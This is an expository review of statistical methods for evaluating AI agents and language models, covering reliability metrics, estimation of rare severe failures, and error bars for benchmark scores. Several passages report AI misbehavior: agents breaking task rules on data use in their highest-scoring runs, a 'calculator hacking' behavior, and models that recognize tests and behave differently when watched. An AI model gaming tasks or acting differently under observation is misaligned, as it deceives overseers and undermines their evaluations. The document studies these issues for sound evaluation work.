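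Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. Other runs used five paraphrases of each instruction, changed the data formats, or made tools fail with 20% probability. After finishing a task, the agent rated its confidence. A language model then checked the records of the runs for rule violations, such as changing a booking without permission.

Accuracy climbed over the 24 months, but overall reliability rose only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Among the dimensions of reliability, calibration improved noticeably, while outcome consistency stayed low. The newest models broke fewer rules, and most agents handled failing tools and changed data formats well, but many models remained sensitive to paraphrases. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA.

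Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model can approach a task in more ways, so its runs differ more. Agents also tended to choose similar types of action in each run but in a different order.

These results need updating for newer models. GPT-6.2 Astra was almost perfectly consistent on the simple questions of Humanity's First Exam, but Claude Opus 5.5 still succeeded in some runs and failed in others on about a quarter of the harder CWE-bench tasks.

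### Consistent failure and the capability objection

A system that fails every task has a perfect outcome consistency of 1. If it also reports zero confidence every time, its Brier score is perfect too. Rabanser and colleagues would accept this up to a point, because they want to separate reliability from capability and say that a weak system can be highly reliable within its limits. They also want the metrics to complement accuracy, and an evaluator who reads them alongside accuracy won't mistake a useless system for a good one.

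A more serious problem is that outcome consistency can fall when a system improves. If System B began to succeed half the time on the questions it used to fail, its average would rise but its outcome consistency would fall from 1 to 0.8. The formula also gives the same value for p and 1 − p. A system that succeeds 20% of the time on every question scores 0.36, the same as System A, which succeeds four times as often.

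This weakens the finding that consistency has barely improved. When models begin to solve tasks they used to fail every time, they often succeed on only some runs, which lowers outcome consistency. A flat trend could therefore mean that models have become more consistent on the tasks they could already solve but less consistent on the new ones. Results for each task would show whether this happened. The effect on the overall score is limited because outcome consistency makes up only a ninth of it.

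A broader objection is that systems might become capable enough to make reliability metrics redundant. Rabanser and colleagues agree that a system with 100% accuracy would be perfectly consistent, but reply that current agents are far from this on realistic tasks and that developers keep building harder tests. While accuracy remains below 100%, two systems with the same accuracy can behave as differently as Systems A and B.

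The reply is convincing for difficult work, but less so for tests where models already score near 100%. For a given average a, outcome consistency can't be lower than (2a − 1)². At an average of 80% it can be anywhere from 0.36 to 1, but at 98% it can't be below 0.92, so measuring it adds little. High accuracy on a fixed test doesn't guarantee robustness, however, since new wordings or data formats can still cause failures. It also doesn't limit the harm from the remaining failures.

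### Weights, overlap and missing measures

Combining several measures into one score requires weights, and the weights can decide which system ranks first. Suppose one system scores 0.6 for consistency and 0.9 for both robustness and predictability, while another scores 0.9 for consistency and 0.7 for the other two. With equal weights, the first leads 0.80 to 0.77. If consistency counts for half and the other two for a quarter each, the second leads 0.80 to 0.75.

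Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their weights are a choice and advise users to look at the metrics that matter for their own purpose. They give the same answer to the objection that consistency isn't always desirable. A brainstorming tool should produce different ideas each time, so its users can leave consistency out. This is a good defence of the separate metrics, but it leaves little reason to rely on the overall score.

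Several measures may also capture largely the same thing. In *AgentLens*, a language model rates each run on five qualities, including how well the agent followed instructions and how pleasant it was to work with. Across 15 systems, the correlations between these ratings ranged from 0.68 to 0.96, so a system that did well on one usually did well on the rest. The automatic checks correlated less with the ratings, from 0.40 to 0.69, so they probably added the most new information.

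Podivilov and colleagues argue that the ratings are still distinct. When they divided each measure by the system's overall index, most of the strong positive correlations disappeared. But the divided measures must add up to a constant, so when one is higher the others must be lower on average, which alone lowers the correlations. Their comparison of two DeepSeek models is better evidence. V4 Pro and V4 Flash had almost the same index, 64.1 and 64.8, but Pro followed instructions more closely and Flash finished more of the work.

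Even twelve metrics can omit something important. The Princeton set measures how much an agent's cost varies but not how high it is. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays. They estimated that the same job on the same model cost $0.08 through one agent and $1.86 through another.

The same study supports measuring compliance separately. Ten of the 312 runs delivered programs that broke the task's rules on data use. Those ten included the seven highest scores, so a user who kept the highest-scoring program would have chosen one that broke the rules. Removing the ten runs hardly changed the gaps between the systems' averages, so a comparison of averages would not have revealed the problem.

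The evidence for the Princeton findings is also narrow. Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks, with one scaffold for each, and they accept that other scaffolds could give quite different results. A system like System B that averages 80% on only 26 airline tasks has a standard error of about eight points, however often an evaluator runs it. The project's online dashboard, Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings*, warns that an agent can be reliable on one kind of task and unreliable on another. Rabanser and colleagues call their framework a starting point. The results so far support using separate measures better than they support any general claim about how fast AI agents are becoming reliable.

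### Publishing results question by question

If evaluators published the results for every question, readers could calculate their own measures, and evaluators would not have to agree on a set. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that AI evaluation cannot become a proper science without such data. When scores on a test rise from one generation of models to the next, the overall figure can't show whether the models have become more capable or the questions have leaked into their training data. It also can't show which questions have become too easy to be useful.

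Test developers in education and psychology try out new questions on a sample of people, then check how hard each question is and whether people who do well on the rest of the test tend to get it right. If strong candidates do no better on a question than weak ones, the question may have a wrong answer key or measure something else. Jiang and colleagues applied this kind of analysis to the results of 66 models on 567 questions from MMLU, and of 72 newer models on 1,000 questions from its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. They have also started OpenEval, a public collection of question-level results.

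With such data, a buyer could recalculate an average for its own mix of questions, which would expose a reversal like the one between the two support systems. An evaluator could also make paired comparisons between companies' models, which Chandrahas could not do for the scores in the Llama 3 report.

Some problems can be diagnosed only from the full record of each run. Kimi K2.6 came last in *AgentLens* with an index of 28.1. Nearly all the written reviews of its runs described the same formatting error in the model's requests to its tools, which Podivilov and colleagues traced to the outside service they used to reach the model rather than to the model itself. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) recommends that evaluators release such records, along with the variance between runs for each task, because the Princeton team's own checks for broken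 rules depend on them.

Publishing everything has a cost, since questions and answers that appear online can end up in training data. An evaluator can reduce this risk by keeping the questions private and releasing only the results, with a number and a category for each question. Outsiders could not look for faulty questions, but they could still calculate most of the metrics. The six task counts from *AgentLens* are enough for all of these:

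| Metric | Result for the GLM-5.1 agent |
|---|---|
| Average success rate | 72.5% |
| pass@5 | 96.9% |
| pass^5 | 46.9% |
| Outcome consistency, corrected for the small number of runs | 0.49 |
| Chance that a retry fixes a failure | 47% |

A paired comparison with another agent would also need the result for each numbered task, because the counts alone do not show whether both agents failed the same tasks.

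## The case for measuring rare and severe failures separately

A system that causes a disaster once in 10,000 runs and otherwise works perfectly has an average success rate of 99.99% and a pass^5 of 99.95%. It will usually score 100% on both in a test of ordinary size, but it will cause about 100 disasters over a million uses. Some evaluators estimate the probability and severity of the worst outcomes directly when one failure can outweigh thousands of successes.

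*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) lists recent failures ranging from an airline chatbot's wrong advice about bereavement fares to agents that affected real systems during cybersecurity tests. An average success rate counts each of these as one failure, regardless of severity. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score for a similar reason.

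### Probability times severity

Risk analysts usually multiply the probability of each kind of failure by its cost and add up the results. A system that fails in one run out of five at a cost of $1 loses an average of 20 cents per run. A system that fails in one run out of 10,000 at a cost of $1 million loses an average of $100 per run, even though it succeeds far more often.

The average cost in a test can be far from this expected cost, because the test may miss the rare, expensive failures. Suppose that failures become ten times rarer each time their cost rises tenfold, from $1 failures in one run out of 100 to $1 million failures in one run out of 100 million. Each of the seven cost levels adds one cent to the expected cost, which is therefore 7 cents per run. A test of 1,000 runs would typically contain ten $1 failures and one $10 failure, for an average of 2 cents. About one test in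 ten would contain a more expensive failure. One test in 100,000 would contain a $1 million failure, and its average would be about $1,000 per run.

Statisticians call such a distribution of costs heavy-tailed. Adding runs improves the estimate slowly, because the average jumps whenever a costlier kind of failure first appears. If the pattern continued with no upper limit on cost, the true average would be infinite and Miller's error bars would be meaningless. It is safer to group failures by severity and estimate a rate for each group.

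### What a clean test shows

For the worst classes, a test will often contain no failures at all. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that would still produce a clean test at least 5% of the time is the one for which

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

If each run fails independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)^n. For small p, this is close to e^(−np), which equals 5% when np is ln 20, or about 3. An evaluator who sees no failures in n runs can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

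After 300 runs with no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1%. A system that fails once in 10,000 runs would pass this test 97% of the time. The table shows the chance that a test of each size finds no failures.

| True failure rate | 300 runs | 520 runs | 2,100 runs | 10,000 runs | 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4.9% | 0.5% | about 0% | about 0% | about 0% |
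| 1 in 1,000 | 74% | 59% | 12% | about 0% | about 0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97% | 95% | 81% | 37% | about 0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.7% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% | 37% |

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this reasoning to eight published test suites. The widely used AdvBench has 520 harmful requests, so a clean result puts the failure rate below 0.57%, or one in 174. A clean result on the largest suite, which has 2,100 questions, puts the rate below one in 701. Kaur considers this strong evidence about harms that occur in 1% of responses, and rejects the view that safety tests are close to worthless. For much rarer harms, the tests are far too small. According to *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026), showing a failure rate below one in a billion by sampling alone would take about three billion clean runs.

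The amount of evidence required also depends on how bad it would be to miss a failure. Kaur imagines a regulator who considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a needless delay, and who at first thinks a model is equally likely to have a given harm rate or half that rate. A test with no harmful outputs needs 915 prompts to satisfy this regulator if the higher rate is 1%, and 92,097 if it is 0.01%.

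Readers can apply the rule of three to a result of zero failures only if they know how many independent runs produced it. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined selected zero or near-zero results from AI developers and found that the number of independent runs was often unclear. One OpenAI result came from repeated runs of a single task, and an Anthropic result counted tasks that the model had attempted 30 times each.

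Estimating the risk of a harm that takes several steps requires a further assumption about whether the agent keeps its progress after a failure. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities sometimes split a task into milestones and start the agent at each one. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that fails all ten attempts at each of four milestones. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, these results support 97.5% confidence that it has at most a 1% chance of finishing the task within 169 single-milestone attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, they support the same claim for only ten attempts.

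### Failures at random and failures on particular inputs

The rule of three also assumes that the evaluator samples runs as they occur in deployment, with a fresh request each time. For example, suppose that one in 2,000 failures is severe for both system A and system B. Both systems fail 20% of the time, so each has a severe failure rate of 1 in 10,000.

System A fails severely on one run in 10,000, regardless of the question. System B fails severely every time on one question in 10,000 and never on the others. If an evaluator tests 300 different questions drawn at random, each system has a 97% chance of showing no severe failures. If the evaluator instead runs ten questions 30 times each, that chance is still 97% for System A but rises to 99.9% for System B, because repeating a question adds no information about System B. Ten questions without a severe failure show only that System B's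 failure rate is below about 26%, at 95% confidence. An evaluator who doesn't know which pattern a system follows should use the number of questions, not runs, as the sample size.

The two patterns also affect users differently. A customer who makes the same request 10,000 times has a 63% chance of at least one severe failure with System A. System B harms only the people who ask the question that triggers the failure, but it fails every time they ask. A developer can block that question after finding it, but an attacker who finds it first can trigger the failure at will.

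If the test draws its questions from a different mix than deployment does, the bound still holds for System A, whose failure rate is the same on every question. It is worthless for System B, because the dangerous question may be absent from the test but common in use. Kaur makes the general point that a test with no failures puts no limit on the failure rate in deployment unless something links the two sets of inputs. Kaur also compared two safety tests with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled each other about three times as closely as they resembled the queries. The queries were ordinary, so the comparison does not show how well the tests represent real attacks.

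Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, gave 5,694 safety-test prompts to a small Qwen model, first five times each and then, in a separate test, 150 times each. The share of unsafe responses was almost the same in both tests, at 7.50% and 7.54%, but the number of prompts that produced at least one unsafe response doubled, from 771 to 1,554. If every prompt had carried the same 7.5% risk, practically all would have produced an unsafe response at least once in 150 runs. The failures were therefore concentrated in a minority of prompts, though much less sharply than System B's.

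Five runs per prompt were therefore enough to measure the average but missed about half of the prompts that could fail. Broadwater and Broadwater then trained a program to predict which of the apparently safe prompts would fail under longer testing. Testing the 10% it ranked riskiest would have found 25% of the hidden failures, compared with 10% for a random choice.

### Refusals that change from run to run

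Many safety tests send each harmful request to a model once and record whether the model refuses. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four open models, 20 times each, using four temperatures and five random seeds (the numbers that start the random draws). A grader sorted the responses into refusals, partial answers and full compliance. The verdict changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the requests, depending on the model.

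Some of those changes came from the different temperatures. With the temperature fixed at zero, verdicts conflicted across five seeds for 5% to 12% of requests, partly because the grader was inconsistent. At a temperature of one, the share was 13% to 24%. All four models have only 7 to 12 billion parameters, and larger ones may be more consistent.

For one Llama model, a single run matched the most common verdict across 20 runs 92.5% of the time. Larsen recommends at least three runs per request, which raised the match to 95%. But the most common verdict is the wrong measure when a single harmful answer matters. If a model refuses a request in 19 runs out of 20 and gives a harmful answer in the other, the most common verdict is a refusal, and three runs would miss the harmful answer 86% of the time.

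The share of unstable requests doesn't measure the rate of severe failures either. Copyright requests were the least stable, with 89% getting the same verdict in fewer than 16 of the 20 runs, compared with 22% of hacking requests and none of the 15 self-harm requests.

Repeated runs reveal many failures that a single run misses. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tested five models on 313 harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them in one run at temperature zero, and at least one harmful answer to 74% in 10,000 runs at temperature one. However, a grader that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would produce a figure of 63% even if the model never gave a harmful answer. The lowest figure after 10,000 runs was 17.9%, for a model that gave harmful answers to 0.3% of the requests in a single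 run.

### Estimating rates too low to observe

Running every request 10,000 times is too expensive for routine use. Angell and colleagues instead use importance sampling, which draws answers from an altered model that produces harmful answers more often and then corrects for the alteration. They create the altered model by shifting the original's internal activations in a direction associated with harmful answers. Each harmful answer then counts in proportion to how likely it was under the original model:

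estimated rate = average of (probability under original / probability under altered model) × (1 if harmful, 0 if not)

Suppose a harmful answer has a probability of 1 in 10,000 under the original model and 1 in 10 under the altered one. In 500 runs, the altered model will produce it about 50 times. Each occurrence counts as 1/1,000 because the answer is 1,000 times as likely under the altered model, so the estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. With 500 runs of the original model, the evaluator would have only a 5% chance of seeing it.

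The method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer runs, but it requires access to a model's internals, and Angell and colleagues tried it only on models that answer without extended reasoning. They also had another model rephrase each request 25 times without trying to defeat the safeguards, and the chance of a harmful answer often shifted by several orders of magnitude. Rephrasing one request about spreading xenophobia raised Llama's chance of a harmful answer from about 1 in 8 million to 28%. A precise estimate for one wording can therefore be a poor guide to how often users will see harmful answers.

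In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small sample of prompts to predict the risk over many more. They measure each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that one run of the prompt produces the unwanted behavior. Most of the risk often comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities, so they predict how high the maximum will be as the number of prompts grows.

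Their method relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. It converts each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p). Under certain conditions, the highest scores lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of prompts. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the sample and extend it. In an invented example, suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has a probability of one in a million, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of 1 in 10,000. On a straight line, each tenfold increase in prompts multiplies the exponent by the same factor, here two thirds:

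| Number of prompts | Highest probability | As a power of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10^−6 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10^−4 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 460 | 10^−2.67 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 60 | 10^−1.78 |

The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a model wrote 100,000 prompts. The team used 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast the highest probability of a harmful output among 10,000 to 90,000 others. To limit computing costs, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which they could calculate without repeated runs.

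The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true maximum 72% of the time. Their average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high, and the simpler method's forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

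Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance that at least one of many prompts would produce the harmful sentence if the model answered each prompt once. Like pass@k, this chance can be high even if the probability for each prompt is low. Forecasts from 1,000 prompts for deployments of up to 500,000 prompts were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

### Judging the estimators

When the true rate is unknown, an evaluator can't easily tell a good estimator from a bad one. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) compared four estimators on language models with one, two or four layers, which are small enough to check by brute force. Each estimator was used to estimate how often a random input would make the model choose a particular next token. Earlier work had measured the true probabilities, which ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a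 billion, by running about four billion inputs.

Two of the estimators search for inputs that trigger the token. For the rarest tokens, they often found none and estimated the probability as zero. A third, called QLD, recombines parts of the model's internal activations to create many artificial examples, and it tended to overestimate the probability. The fourth, Parulekar and Liu's own, breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. If one case in ten passes a first threshold, one in ten of those passes a second, and so on through six thresholds, the event has a probability of one in a million. This estimator was less biased than QLD, but its errors varied more from token to token.

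The best estimator depended on how heavily underestimates were penalized. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized roughly equally, the new method was best on the one-layer and four-layer models and about as good as QLD on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized more, QLD was best because most of its errors were overestimates.

Parulekar and Liu propose a scoring rule that makes this choice explicit. The rule is based on the ratio of the estimate to the true value, gives a finite penalty to an estimate of zero, and has a setting for how much more to penalise underestimates. At one setting, a tenfold underestimate and a tenfold overestimate receive the same penalty. At the setting that favoured QLD, the penalty for the underestimate is nearly five times as large. An evaluator should therefore decide how harmful each kind of error would be before choosing an estimator.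 Someone deciding whether to release a model may prefer estimates that tend to be too high, while someone dividing a limited budget among many possible risks may prefer the least biased ones.

The comparison is weakest for the rarest events. A token with a probability of one in a billion would appear about four times in four billion inputs, so its "true" rate is uncertain by about half. Nobody has shown that the same ranking holds for models of modern size, and Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence rather than safety certificates.

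### When behavior changes after the test

All these forecasts can fail if deployment differs from the test. Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, and they checked their forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude. In deployment, attackers change their prompts when the first ones fail, and developers change the system itself. Pan and colleagues argue that evidence about reliability stops being valid when the model, its tools or its data change, and that a claim is meaningless unless it states what counts as failure and the operating conditions.

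The best reply is to base forecasts on recent use and check them after release. OpenAI did this in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The team took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the next response, and counted how often each of 20 kinds of misbehavior occurred. Predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. When the rate of a kind of misbehavior changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted the direction 84% of the time.

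However, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. The worst miss was for a behavior called calculator hacking, which the simulation predicted in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies but which occurred in 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, which engineers may be able to fix. Their threshold for detecting new kinds of misbehavior was about 0.003%, and a failure at that rate would still happen about 30 times in a million replies.

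### Who decides what is severe

Counting all failures equally is a judgement about severity, and often a worse one than weighting them by how much harm they do. Critics can also object that these weights are a matter of opinion. Two evaluators may disagree by a factor of ten about how harmful a privacy breach is, and their estimates of total risk will then differ by the same factor.

Reporting a separate rate for each severity class reduces the disagreement, because readers can weight the classes themselves. Some disagreement remains, because someone still has to define the classes. In Larsen's study, the share of requests with conflicting verdicts was 17.8% when partial answers counted as harmful and 11.4% when they counted as refusals. Evaluators should at least settle such definitions before they see the results.

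### Models that recognize a test

If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, more runs measure its test behavior more precisely but not its behavior in real use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) found that leading models can tell records of tests from records of real use well above chance. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports that in about 9% of the records from one alignment evaluation, Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned that it might be in a test. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which misbehavior increased after researchers suppressed a model's awareness of being tested. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

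Simulated deployment partly helps here too. Because the conversations are real, the new model showed signs of suspecting a test about as rarely as models do in actual use. But the method works best for ordinary requests. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, points out that many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that developers probably don't yet give to models, so a model given such a task has good reason to suspect a test. Past conversations will contain few of these tasks, and Williams and colleagues still consider traditional stress tests crucial for the rarest and most serious risks.

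## Whether the test questions are the target or a sample of it

The error bar on an average success rate depends on whether the evaluator wants to measure performance on the test questions alone or on a larger set they represent. In the first case, called benchmark accuracy, the score is uncertain only because answers vary from run to run. In the second, called generalized accuracy, it is also uncertain because a different selection of questions might have been easier or harder. This choice affects pass@k and pass^k as much as the average.

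Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) drew this distinction in the NIST report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3). The average score is the usual estimate of both targets, but it is a more certain estimate of benchmark accuracy.

### One score, two standard errors

The error bar for generalized accuracy needs both question noise and run noise, while the one for benchmark accuracy needs only run noise. For n questions with K runs each, this gives

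benchmark standard error = √(average of p × (1 − p) / (n × K))

generalized standard error = √((variance of p across questions + average of p × (1 − p) / K) / n)

On a test of 100 questions, the two invented systems come out like this:

| | Benchmark accuracy, one run each | Generalized accuracy, one run each | Benchmark accuracy, four runs each | Generalized accuracy, four runs each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
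| System A | 4 points | 4 points | 2 points | 2 points |
| System B | 0 points | 4 points | 0 points | 4 points |

One pass gives System B's benchmark accuracy exactly, because a second pass would give the same results. The choice of target makes no difference for System A, because every question is equally hard for it.

With one run per question, the ordinary formula gives 4 points for both systems. That figure is correct for generalized accuracy but only an upper limit for benchmark accuracy. When NIST compared methods on GPQA-Diamond, a test of advanced science questions, the ordinary intervals for benchmark accuracy were much wider than necessary.

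Two runs per question are enough to estimate the smaller error, because the average of p × (1 − p) is half the expected share of questions on which the two runs disagree. That average is about 0.16 for System A, whose runs disagree on about 32% of questions, and 0 for System B, whose runs never disagree.

The choice of target can also change the conclusion of a comparison. According to NIST, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. For example, the improved version of System B solves three more of the 100 questions, so it is certainly 3 points better on this list. But the 95% confidence interval for its improvement on other questions runs from −0.3 to +6.3 points, so it might be no better on those.

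### When the list is the target

Benchmark accuracy is the right target when the questions matter in themselves. A software company that runs the same 200 checks before every release wants to know how its agent does on those checks. The same goes for a list of known security flaws to repair, or a set of open problems in mathematics. Treating the choice of questions as a source of random error in these cases would overstate the uncertainty.

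Sometimes the list is the target but is too long to run in full. *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (Wu, Nair and Candès, 2026) treats this as inference about a finite population. If an evaluator runs a random m of the list's N questions, the variance from the choice of questions is multiplied by 1 − m/N. For System B and a list of 500 questions, running 100 of them gives a standard error of 3.6 points instead of 4, running 400 gives 0.9 points instead of 2, and running all 500 leaves no error from the choice of questions.

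Most claims about AI systems go beyond the particular questions on the test. Anyone who uses a score on 15 competition problems to judge a model's mathematical skill needs the wider error bar, and ignoring it can be a serious mistake. *Can We Count on LLMs?* tested how well GPT-4 counted items in a list. The model's accuracy changed with the wording of the request, the length of the list and the kind of item, by far more than sampling error could explain. A test with only one wording and one kind of list would have given a precise figure that applied only to that narrow task.

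The same choice arises for anything an evaluator selects, including graders. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) describes a study in which three language models rated how appropriate language learners' responses were. One measure of the ratings' reliability was 0.93 when the three models were treated as a sample of all capable models, and 0.98 when they were treated as the only models of interest. Both figures are legitimate, but the higher one supports only a claim about those three models. The paper recommends that reports state which claim they make, and evaluators should also state whether their test questions are the target or a sample.

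### Questions that nobody drew at random

Generalized accuracy depends on a population of questions, which is often unclear. Miller's formulas assume that the test questions are a random draw from it. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that only 17.1% used any random sampling and 7.0% used nothing else. At least some questions were written by hand in 43.3% of the benchmarks, and 42.6% reused material from earlier ones. For 12.3%, the only method was to take whatever data was easy to get.

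A defender of generalized accuracy can answer that the population is all the questions the same people would have produced by the same method. The error bar then shows how much the score might change if they built the test again. That is worth knowing, but it may have little to do with the questions users will ask. Bean and colleagues mention tests that reuse problems from AIME, a competition that bans calculators. Its problems therefore use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so the score would not predict how a model handles larger numbers. Ten times as many AIME problems would shrink the error bar without fixing this. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* also distinguishes generalizing to more questions drawn the same way from generalizing to the ability itself.

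Bean and colleagues describe the questions in any benchmark as "effectively a sample from a much larger conceptual set", and they recommend that developers define that set and then sample from it. That seems better than giving up on generalized accuracy, because readers will generalize from the score whatever its error bar describes. If the questions are not a random sample, the generalized standard error is best read as a lower bound on the uncertainty.

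Even that minimum is too low if many questions share a source. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the effect on GSM-Symbolic, which makes many problems from each of its school mathematics templates by changing the details. Every simulated test used a small Qwen model's answers to 100 problems, but the number of templates those problems came from varied.

| Composition of the test | Standard deviation of the score | Ordinary 95% intervals that contained the true score |
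|---|---|---|
| 100 templates, 1 problem each | 2.7 points | 99% |
| 50 templates, 2 problems each | 3.9 points | 92% |
| 20 templates, 5 problems each | 6.6 points | 69% |
| 10 templates, 10 problems each | 9.2 points | 51% |

The ordinary intervals were about equally wide in every row, because the formula uses the same count of 100 problems each time. Resampling whole templates, a method similar to clustered standard errors, raised the last figure from 51% to 85%. Such corrections have too little information when there are very few sources. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a software repair test, all come from 12 code repositories. When 40 tasks all came from one repository, resampling gave intervals that never contained the true score, because data from one repository can't be used to estimate how much repositories differ.

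Qiu takes the missing information from earlier results. If V problems share each source and their scores have a correlation of ρ, the evaluator multiplies the ordinary standard error by √(1 + (V − 1) × ρ). With ten problems per template and an estimated ρ of 0.74, the factor is 2.8. With this correction, between 93% and 98% of intervals contained the true score for average success rates on the concentrated tests, but for pass@16 the share was as low as 76%.

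### How a mixed model works

The estimates so far are simple averages with a formula for their error. Keller and colleagues compare them with generalized linear mixed models, which describe how the results might have come about. Researchers in other sciences have long used such models, but those who evaluate AI still rarely do.

A mixed model first converts each success rate p into log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). A rate of 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 1.39 and 20% becomes −1.39. Log-odds can take any value, so the model can add and subtract effects without predicting a success rate below 0% or above 100%.

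In the simplest version, each system has an ability and each question has a difficulty:

log-odds of success = ability of the system − difficulty of the question

The table shows the success rates this implies for two systems whose abilities are one unit apart.

| Difficulty of the question | Ability 1.39 | Ability 2.39 |
|---|---|---|
| −2 (easy) | 97% | 99% |
| 0 (average) | 80% | 92% |
| +2 (hard) | 35% | 60% |

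The model treats the abilities as fixed effects because the evaluator wants to know about these particular systems. It treats the difficulties as random effects, usually drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, because the questions represent a larger population of questions. This mixture of fixed and random effects gives the model its name. A computer then finds the abilities and the width of the curve that best explain the observed results.

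Generalized accuracy is the average success rate over the whole curve, not the success rate on a question of average difficulty. If difficulties have a standard deviation of 2, the weaker system in the table has a generalized accuracy of about 70%, because hard questions lower its average more than easy ones raise it.

A mixed model can use the data more efficiently than a simple average. When many systems answer the same questions, their combined results show how hard each question is, which helps the evaluator interpret every system's score. The mixed model also estimates how much of the variation comes from questions and how much from runs.

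This approach requires assumptions, which in the simplest version are that question difficulties follow a bell curve and that a question that is hard for one system is equally hard for all the others. Systems A and B violate both. System A has log-odds of 1.39 on every question, so for it the difficulties don't vary. System B's success rates of 0% and 100% correspond to log-odds of minus and plus infinity, which no bell curve produces. If both systems took the same test, no single set of difficulties would fit them both.

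### NIST's results for 22 models

Keller and colleagues tried the approach on simulated data and on the results of 22 leading models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge questions in many languages). On GPQA-Diamond, all the methods gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy but different intervals. The simple average gave the widest intervals. Averaging over several runs per question narrowed them, and the mixed model narrowed them further. NIST adds that the mixed model must be well specified, meaning that its assumptions have to fit the data.

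The estimated difficulties were higher for chemistry questions than for physics or biology questions. The difficulty labels from the people who wrote the questions were only weakly related to the models' results, so an evaluator who used those labels to build a balanced sample could end up with an unbalanced one.

NIST also used the mixed model to contrast the table problems with the logic problems, two BIG-Bench Hard tasks that each averaged about 83%. The table problems had less run noise and more question noise. With equal numbers of questions and one run of each, the ordinary formula would give both tasks about the same error bar. But the error bar for benchmark accuracy should be smaller for the table problems, because less of their variation comes from the runs. The choice of target therefore matters more for the table problems.

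### Models with more levels

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK's AI Security Institute, is a more elaborate version. It models several levels at once, with runs inside questions, questions inside topics and topics inside broader fields. It is Bayesian, so the evaluator also has to choose priors.

The levels share information through partial pooling, which pulls each group's estimate towards the average of related groups, more strongly when the group has less data. Suppose a system averages 80% across many topics but gets only two of five questions right on one. If true success rates typically differ by about ten points between topics, partial pooling would put that topic at roughly 70%. With 200 correct answers out of 500, the estimate would stay close to 40%. Luettgau and colleagues recommend the method especially for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points,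 which are common when a single agent task can cost hundreds of dollars.

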